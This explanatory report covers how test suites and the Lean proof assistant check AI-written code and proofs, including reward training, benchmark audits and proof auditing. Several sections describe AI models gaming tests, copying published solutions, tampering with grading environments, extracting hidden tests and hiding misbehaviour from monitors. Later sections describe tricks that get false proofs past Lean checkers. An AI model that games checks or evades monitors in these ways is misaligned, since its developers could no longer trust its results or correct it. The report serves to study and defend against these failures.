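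Inputs that must meet a condition cause the same trouble. To test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, Claessen and Hughes generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Longer random lists are less likely to be sorted, so in one run 81 of the 100 remaining lists had at most one element. They also tested unification, which makes two expressions match by filling in their variables. All the tests passed, but in more than 95% of them one of the expressions was a bare variable, which matches almost anything. They then generated each pair from a single expression by replacing random parts of it with variables in two different ways, which reduced the share of trivial cases to between 20% and 25%.

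AI agents also have difficulty writing generators. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, choosing faults that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. One fault appears only when a configuration file splits a table into three or more sections with other material between them. The agents had to work out from the documentation which rules should hold and write tests for them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the faults, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%.

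In a sample of missed faults, 62% were missed because of the generator. Half of these generators drew values from too narrow a range. The others had a filter that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the fault. Agents have good reason to add filters, because a program may do anything with an input it was never meant to accept, and a test failure on such an input is a false reject. But every valid input that a filter removes makes a false accept more likely.

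### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

Liu and colleagues used generated inputs to measure how many wrong programs HumanEval had been accepting. Their system, EvalPlus, first used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem. It then produced about 1,000 more by altering these at random, for instance by changing a number by one or repeating a list element. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers wrote conditions that valid inputs must meet, so the system could discard invalid ones. A program passed if its results matched those of a reference solution.

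The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, because the new tests rejected 20 of the 145 programs that the old ones had accepted. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two openly available models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests moved ahead of it on the new ones.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the inputs. The choice of inputs mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues reduced the suite to about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly for having caught wrong programs from other models, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score on the full suite.

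Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999, because a missing pair of brackets applied the limit for 30-day months to every month. A correct program would have failed when compared with that solution on that date, so the researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

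### Rules written by language models

EvalPlus generated the inputs but relied on existing solutions to determine the correct outputs. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that also writes the rules. It reads a module's code and documentation, looks for explicitly claimed properties, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is at fault, then reports a bug or revises the test. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

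How many such reports are real depends on the stage at which somebody counts them.

| What the researchers examined | Share that proved real |
|---|---|
| 30 raw test failures, sampled at random (Naziri and colleagues) | 9 (30%) |
| 50 agent reports, sampled from the 80% that a model scored highest (Maaz and colleagues) | 28 (56%) |
| The 21 agent reports that a model ranked highest (Maaz and colleagues) | 18 (86%) |
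| 180 reports that people had read and reproduced before sending them to developers (Naziri and colleagues) | 109 confirmed (61%), 3 rejected, 68 awaiting an answer |

The share among all 984 reports is probably below 56%, because the sample left out the lowest-scored fifth. The two reviewers agreed only weakly before they discussed their verdicts, and they judged just 32% of the reports both valid and worth sending to the developers. Developers confirmed 109 faults for Naziri and colleagues, of which 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports.

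The 30% is the relevant figure for a machine check that rejects a program whenever a property fails. Some of the false alarms come from wrong rules. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. For some years in the Julian calendar it returns another day, and the maintainers explained that this was intended. The share of false alarms would probably be lower for newly written AI programs, which contain more faults than widely used libraries.

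Sorting real failures from false alarms still requires the kind of judgment that machine checks are meant to replace. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, a language model discarded the failures it considered false, and the researchers did not review the discarded ones. Still, the agent's tests found faults that simpler automatic testing would have missed. Of the 180 reports, 24 concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught errors, and the other 156 described wrong results, which a test can detect only if it includes a rule that correct results must satisfy.

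### One model writing both the program and the rules

A developer may ask the same model to write both a program and the properties used to test it. Suppose the model misreads the `has_close_elements` task as applying only to unequal numbers and writes the faulty function from the start of the report. It then writes the rule that the function must return `True` exactly when the list contains two *unequal* numbers closer together than the threshold. The function satisfies this rule on every list, so $p = 0$, and the chance of missing the fault is $(1-0)^n = 1$ for any number of inputs $n$.

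A different kind of rule might expose the mistake. If two numbers are closer together than the threshold, moving one of them toward the other must leave the answer `True`. This rule doesn't mention equality, so a model could write it even after misreading the problem. The faulty function returns `True` for `[2.0, 2.1]` with a threshold of 0.5 but `False` for `[2.0, 2.0]`, which breaks the rule. To catch this, the generator must sometimes make the two numbers equal, and a model that treats equal numbers as irrelevant may filter them out.

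Claessen and Hughes had a similar experience with two programs they wrote to test whether logical statements contradict each other. They wrote both programs assuming that no part of a statement would repeat a term. The generator produced statements with repeats, and the two programs gave different results, which exposed the assumption. A shared assumption stays hidden only if both programs go wrong in the same way or the generator never produces an input that violates it.

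None of these studies measured how often a model repeats its own misunderstanding in its tests, but Naziri and colleagues found two ways an existing program can influence the tests written for it. First, the agent took the property it was testing from the documentation in 78% of its tests and from the program's code in 14%. A property taken from faulty code may restate the fault. Second, the agent revised its tests after seeing them fail. In one case, it reported that a PyTorch function failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange, but the final test no longer generated such calls, so it held no evidence of the fault.

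To keep the tests from copying the program's mistakes, a model that has not seen the program can write the rules from the task description. Maaz and colleagues describe a 2025 system by He and colleagues that works this way and returns any failures to the model writing the code. It produced better programs than a similar procedure with hand-picked examples. However, an ambiguous task description can still mislead both models in the same way. Mutation testing, in which a tester plants faults in the program, reveals weak rules but not a misreading that the program and the rules share. Somebody has to compare the rules with the original request to find that, and Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers often overlook such mistakes.

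## Training and selecting models against a test suite

Developers can use a test suite to train the model that writes programs, as well as to grade the programs. The test result serves as a verifiable reward, a training signal that comes from a machine check instead of a human or model grader. For code, the reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it does not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. Comments and explanations can't raise this reward, but training makes the model more likely to write any program that passes, including a wrong one.

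DeepSeek-R1 used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several programs for one task, the tests give each program $i$ a reward $r_i$, and GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes programs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model submits eight patches for `page_count`, and the suite contains only the original three tests. One patch is right, two are the faulty `items // per_page + 1`, and five fail. The right patch and the two faulty ones each get an $A_i$ of +1.29, and the failures get −0.77, so training encourages the faulty patch as strongly as the right one. If the suite also includes the test with 20 products, only the right patch passes. It gets +2.65, and the faulty patches get −0.38.

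### How many passing programs are right

Developers also use tests for selection. They have a model write many candidates and keep one that passes, or they keep all the passing ones as examples for further training. In both cases they need to know what share of the passing programs are right, and that depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a suite passes 95% of right programs and 8% of wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the attempts is right, then

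$$\text{share of passes that are right} = \frac{0.95\,q}{0.95\,q + 0.08\,(1-q)}.$$

| Right programs in 1,000 attempts | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 285 | 56 | 84% |
| 100 (10%) | 95 | 72 | 57% |
| 20 (2%) | 19 | 78 | 20% |

On tasks the model often solves, passing the same suite is fairly good evidence that a program is correct, but on tasks it rarely solves, a pass is misleading. Letting the model try until something passes doesn't help, because in the last row the first program to pass is still wrong four times out of five. Reducing false accepts from 8% to 1% would raise the share of passing programs that are correct in that row from 20% to 66%, while eliminating false rejects would leave it at 20%.

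Wrong programs can pass the tests and get into training data. SWE-smith, a project that builds training tasks for coding agents, released 5,016 agent runs that its developers had kept because the patches passed the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the problem report described. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Further model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked these labels.

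### Errors that repeat

An error rate of 8% can describe two different kinds of test suite. In one, every wrong program has an 8% chance of passing each time it runs, as can happen with flaky tests. In the other, 8% of wrong programs pass every time and the rest never do. Ordinary unit tests are much closer to the second kind, since the same program gives the same results on the same inputs.

Random errors average out over many attempts. A wrong program earns an average reward of 0.08 and a right one 0.95, so training still favours right programs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

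Training can amplify a test suite's repeated errors instead of averaging them out, because it rewards wrong programs that pass as well as right ones. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, 10 of a model's programs pass, 2 of them right and 8 wrong. If training makes both kinds eight times as common, 80 of the next 100 programs pass, 16 of them right and 64 wrong. The model's score has risen from 10% to 80%, but only 16% of its programs are right. With the same tests, 64 of the 84 wrong programs now pass, or 76%. An audit before training would have found a rate of about 8%.

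This calculation assumes that training favours every passing program equally, but an error that the model can trigger at will may do more damage. In one study covered by the survey, researchers trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

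### Training with weak and strong tests

Many test suites have errors that a model could find. For an audit, Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the task. In the June 2026 version of the audit, the tests for about 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 25% in the training set R2E-Gym, accepted at least one wrong patch.

The November revision lowered the SWE-bench rate to 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), because on 3 of the 14 tasks counted in the first version, the only passing patches were the developers' own fix. The rate rose to 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches, so it depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. The revision's range for R2E-Gym is 2 to 4 of 16 tasks. In these figures, a patch is wrong if it behaves differently from the developers' fix on at least one input. If only inputs that the problem report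 describes are counted, the two SWE-bench rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%.

An audit like this shows that wrong patches can pass, but not how training on the tests affects a model. Zhang (2026) studied this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, registering the main comparison and its success criterion before collecting the data. Two copies of a small coding model trained on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came only from the roughly 105 extra tests per task that EvalPlus generated. Zhang trained five such pairs for 400 steps and scored both copies with extra tests on tasks that neither had trained on.

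The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the copies trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on the new tasks, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap of under 1.5 points as acceptable. In this experiment, the weak original tests inflated the training score without measurably harming what the model learned.

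Zhang then examined the 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Under rules that a person had approved, 47.6% of them were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as a mistake in the extra tests, an input that the task did not allow or a time limit. The share judged wrong was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more of these other cases, so counting every disagreement between two suites as a false accept would seriously overcount false accepts.

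An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, where the disagreements would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, kept those that passed the original tests, and measured what share of them failed the extra tests. Results were similar for two other small models.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit's score for a task and the share of its rewarded programs that failed the extra tests | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
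| How much higher that share was on flagged tasks than on the others, in percentage points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of the disputed programs that proved wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The share of disputed programs among the first model's rewarded programs did not clearly change during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced most of the common wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to look for new ones. Even so, in 11.9% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so the reward was entirely misdirected.

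It is unclear whether larger models would behave the same way, since these had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short exercises. Five pairs of runs also can't reliably detect a gap smaller than 1.5 points. There was no growth in the groups where only disputed programs passed in a preregistered continuation to 800 steps. This evidence is solid for DeepSeek-Coder but not for Llama, where the test would probably have missed a rise of four points. The extra tests also contain mistakes, and all the training tasks came from one benchmark.

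### Accidental passes and deliberate exploitation

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, distinguishes such accidental false accepts from deliberate exploitation. Accidental false accepts occur because the tests cover too little or do not match the task. In exploitation, the model uses a shortcut, such as finding the published solution or interfering with the tests.

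A copied solution is usually right, so a pass is the correct test result. But that pass isn't evidence that the model can solve such problems, and rewarding it in training teaches the model to look for answers instead of working them out. Better tests can't fix this, because the copied program would pass them too.

The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and turned off the network for tasks that did not need it. When the team examined one model's runs with these safeguards in place, most of the shortcuts they looked for were no longer associated with a higher pass rate. The exception was retrieving a solution, which occurred in 4.3% of runs. Of those runs, 72.3% passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs.

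Exploiting flaws in a test can also make a measurement almost uninterpretable, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) showed in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

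| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ so much partly because there are few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long ones. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Any undetected cheating would inflate the estimate.

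METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Defences and their gaps

The most common defence is to hide the tests, as SWE-bench does. But training still rewards any program that passes, so it can reinforce a wrong one even if the model never sees the tests. Models can also sometimes extract information about hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tasks.

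Hiding the tests also makes it more important that the task text states everything they require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, another set of training tasks, by two AI models and their coding agents. The audit concluded that the tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) would reject a correct fix, and both models confirmed 963 of these. Each verdict required an actual alternative fix that the tests rejected. Honest work earns a reward less often on such tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models able to alter their own evaluation learned to do so most readily when legitimate solutions rarely earned a reward.

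A second defence is to separate the candidate program from the software that grades it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could get full marks by tampering with that environment, without changing any of the project's code. The revised benchmark extracts the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. Tampering outside the patch no longer affects the score, but a wrong patch can still pass if the tests miss the error. After engineers had spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark, Rajan sampled 100 of its 642 tasks and found that the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch. Each of those patches failed a new test that the reference solution passed.

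Turning off network access prevents agents from looking up published solutions. One model had copied them on 351 of the tasks it solved in SWE-Bench Pro, and when Dan and colleagues blocked the site it had copied from, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. An agent now has no connection except to the model that runs it. This doesn't remove solutions that the model memorised in training, as GPT-5.2 appeared to have done in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. It may also lead agents to try other workarounds. Some that could not fetch a solution altered other software in their environment, so the benchmark also needs the fresh copy.

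Developers can also update the tests during training. In Zhang's experiment, programs that the model wrote while training revealed weak tests for 74 tasks that had passed the earlier audit. Repairs can focus on a few task suites, because the 18 worst of the 250 accounted for about half of the disputed programs. But the new tests need checking too. A language model wrote repair tests for Rajan, and 61.9% of them failed on the reference solution. In one trial, a model acting as judge rated 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

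The Qwen Team updated a monitor rather than the tests. The monitor checked each run for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. An AI reviewer regularly examined recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
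| Passed, and the monitor found no shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, but the monitor found a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, but the share of runs that passed without a detected shortcut rose by half. A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the worse model. However, the monitor used in training also produced these figures, so any shortcut it missed would count as an honest pass. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from less cheating and how much from cheating that is harder to detect. METR similarly warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already concealed some of its misbehaviour.

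The last defence is to review the runs that pass. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests written in advance miss faults that show up only in a particular program. In its system, one AI agent compares a passing program with the task text, looks for requirements the program may violate and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the program fails it. A second agent then discards tests for anything the task did not require. The system rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) on five benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

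These rejections are easier to verify than a reviewer's opinion, because anyone can rerun the tests. But they still depend on a model's interpretation of what the task text requires, which seems to matter a great deal. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing runs on DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. On an updated version of DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. The two studies used different models and runs, and Rajan required three model verdicts against each patch and calls the result a lower bound, but the gap is still too wide for either figure to serve as the benchmark's error rate.

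Reviewing every run is also expensive. Yao and colleagues audited a random sample of runs for each task and applied the resulting tests to the others. On three of the benchmarks, this caught 72.4% of the faulty passes for 15.4% of the cost, but it can miss a fault that occurs only in runs outside the sample.

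## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and how to audit the check

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof covers every case in its statement, even when there are infinitely many. The checker only has to verify that each step follows from the ones before it.

A long proof can be too much for human readers to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and were "99% sure" it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales then started a project to have a computer check every step. The project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of formal proof, as Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem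 Prover* (2026).

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians today. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Anyone can cite these theorems in a new proof instead of proving them again. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives this library as his main reason for using Lean.

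### From a statement to a proof object

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names and states the theorem. `P` and `Q` stand for any two propositions, such as "this list is sorted" and "this list has no repeats". `∧` means "and" and the arrow means "implies", so the theorem is that if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold. The word `by` opens the proof script, a series of instructions for building a proof. `intro h` assumes that P and Q hold and labels this assumption `h`. The last line joins the two halves of `h` in the opposite order.

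A large part of Lean, the elaborator, runs the script and produces a proof object, which for this theorem is one short expression:

```lean
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The expression is a function that turns any proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P". Proofs can take this form because Lean's logic, a version of type theory, treats each statement as a type and each proof as a value of that type. In ordinary programming, types are kinds of data such as numbers and text, and many compilers reject a program that passes text to a function that requires a number. Lean uses the same sort of check to reject a proof of P where the next step requires a proof of Q.

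Lean's kernel, the small core that checks finished proofs, computes the type of each part of the expression, starting with the innermost parts.

| Part of the proof object | Its type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | `P ∧ Q` | Assumption |
| `And.right h` | `Q` | The right half of a proof of "P and Q" proves Q. |
| `And.left h` | `P` | The left half proves P. |
| `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | `Q ∧ P` | A proof of Q and a proof of P together prove "Q and P". |
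| The whole function | `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, for all `P` and `Q` | It turns the assumption into the conclusion. |

The last type matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the two halves were in their original order, the fourth row would give `P ∧ Q` and the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel checks long proofs the same way, and a proof can use any theorem the kernel has already accepted.

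Lean's check would establish nothing if Lean's rules contradicted each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into type theory of Lean's kind, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Doubting that Lean's logic is consistent is therefore close to doubting that set theory is.

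### Why the finder need not be trusted

The kernel needs three things: a statement $S$, a proof object $\pi$ and a list of axioms $A$, which are statements assumed without proof. If the kernel works correctly, then

$$K(S, \pi, A) = \text{accept} \implies S \text{ follows from } A.$$

The formula does not depend on whether a mathematician wrote $\pi$ by hand or a language model produced it after a million failed attempts. Replacing the last two lines of `swap` with `tauto`, a Mathlib command that searches for a proof, might produce a different proof object, but the kernel would check that one too. A bad search method can therefore waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept a false statement.

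A correct kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, so every proof it accepts is right, even on tasks that a model rarely solves. On those tasks, most of the programs that pass a test suite can be wrong. Training a model against such a kernel also can't teach it to prove false statements.

These guarantees hold only if the kernel has no exploitable fault and the finder cannot interfere with it. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds because Lean is also a programming language, and a proof script can run its own programs in the same process as the kernel while Lean compiles it. An AI system that writes a proof can therefore run code alongside its checker, much as agents in the original SWE-Bench Pro worked in the environment where their tests would run.

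### The audit in order

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists questions to ask about any claim that Lean has verified a result, especially if an AI system wrote the code. The auditor must check whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

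Compiling a formal proof can take a lot of work. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

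Once the code compiles, the auditor looks for placeholders. Lean users write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean treats the statement as proved so that they can work on other parts. A file containing `theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry` compiles with only a warning. If even a minor lemma uses `sorry`, no theorem that relies on it is fully proved. A text search for `sorry` can miss a placeholder that another command inserts.

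Listing the axioms closes that gap. The command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A hidden placeholder shows up as `sorryAx`. For `swap` the list is empty, but most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
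| `Classical.choice` | Picking an element from any collection known to have one |
| `Quot.sound` | Treating related objects as equal after grouping them into classes |

Any other name on the list needs an explanation, because the author may have assumed the hard part of the proof as an axiom. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also warns about `native_decide`, a command that uses Lean's compiler for part of the verification, so the auditor must trust much more software than the kernel.

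A proof can have no placeholders and no extra axioms and still prove something other than it seems to. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line trick, which works like this:

```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem odd_sum : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication, and one times zero is zero, so the kernel correctly accepts this proof. Rute's version passed the build, a kernel recheck and the axiom list, and Lean still displayed the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. The notation misleads only the person who reads it, so presentation matters again when somebody has to interpret what the machine accepted.

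To catch it, the auditor fixes the statement beforehand in a separate file, often called the challenge, with no code from the proof's author. A tool named `comparator` then checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement, including the definitions behind each symbol. In the challenge file, the plus sign would have its normal meaning, so the two statements would differ. The comparison can't detect an error in the challenge, so people still have to read that file against the original problem.

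The auditor then uses a program to export the proof object, along with every definition and theorem it uses, to a data file that contains no executable code. This protects against scripts that tamper with the kernel during compilation. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a fault that let such a script make the kernel accept any theorem. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the script had to run in the same process as the kernel, and a check with `comparator` was not affected.

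Finally, the auditor replays the exported proof in checkers that other people have written, preferably in other programming languages. This guards against faults in the official kernel, since a false proof would have to get past every checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces the command `lake check`, which exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other checkers.

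*What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, uses seven small files to show why no step can replace the others. All seven compile. One correctly proves that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies the number 1 as prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six tricks. A third skips the kernel during the build, and only a replay catches it. The other three change a definition or a type and pass every kernel check, including one by a separate checker. To catch these, someone has to read the statement and its definitions, or have fixed both in advance.

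### When the kernel itself is wrong

A soundness fault lets a checker accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's checkers had very few of these faults for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026.

The best-documented case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of his report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

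The fault concerned data types that users define by listing the ways to build their members. When the definition of one type appears inside another, the kernel rewrites it in a simpler form. Any parameter of the type that wasn't used to build a member disappeared during this rewriting, so the kernel never checked it. A script could put an invalid expression in that parameter and derive `False`. Lean's normal front end does check the parameter, so the script had to send its definition directly to the kernel.

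Exporting the proof did not help, because the fault was in how the official kernel read the definition. The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda did check the parameter, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated fault that made it wrongly accept the expression the kernel skipped. The nanoda fault had been reported and fixed a week before the Lean one. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

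De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two separate faults, but only with up-to-date versions of both. The general argument is simple. Let $E_i$ be the set of false proofs that checker $i$ accepts. A false proof survives a replay in $k$ checkers only if it belongs to

$$E_1 \cap E_2 \cap \dots \cap E_k.$$

Adding a checker can only shrink this set, by an amount that depends on how different the checkers are. The record for 2026 gives mixed support to the usual reassurance, repeated in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, that a fault in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

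| Fault in the official kernel | Also got past | Stopped by |
|---|---|---|
| Interference by a script in the same process | Nothing outside that process | A replay of the exported proof |
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz "disproof") | lean4lean, and an old nanoda through a separate fault | An up-to-date nanoda |
| A step that extracts data from a proof where the rules forbid it | nanoda | lean4lean, as Lean's developers believe |

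lean4lean is a checker by Mario Carneiro, written in Lean itself. It had the second fault because its treatment of data types was copied from the official kernel. The third fault comes from Lean's notes on a later release, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. So different authors and programming languages reduce the number of shared errors but don't eliminate them.

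A better defence is to prove that a checker can't accept a false proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, and the work had already uncovered one soundness fault. By the summer of 2026, the proof still did not cover the data types behind the Collatz case. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, then supervised Claude models in writing another checker, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which it is all true. `False` has no such model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

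The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The proof covers the checking algorithm but not the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate the checker into a Rust version called con-ron and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same error is very unlikely to appear in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, so de Moura recommends running both checkers.

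Faults outside the kernel can also produce a false "checked" mark. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The proof exploited a fault in a basic function for cutting up text, which the company had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. All these false proofs were demonstrations, and Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to.

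### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Soon there was a much larger proof to check with these defences. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

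Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no proof written for human readers. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. According to the note, serious work began on 6 October and the final result came on 16 November. Some early reports mentioned a 250,000-page written draft, but Alpöge later said the figure was a joke and apologised for it.

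Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his checks on the day of the release. The table shows their status at 22:05 UTC, taken from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the failure each check guards against.

| Check | Result | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Missing or broken parts |
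| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical byte for byte | A doctored library |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones | Placeholders and extra assumptions |
| Replay every file in the official kernel | All accepted | Proofs that skipped the kernel during the build |
| Compare the five theorems with a separate challenge file, using con-leche | All five match | Altered statements or definitions |
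| Replay the full export in nanoda | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds | Faults in the official kernel |
| Replay the full export in con-leche | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds | Faults that the official kernel and nanoda share |
| Check every file in lean4lean | All accepted | The same, with a further implementation |

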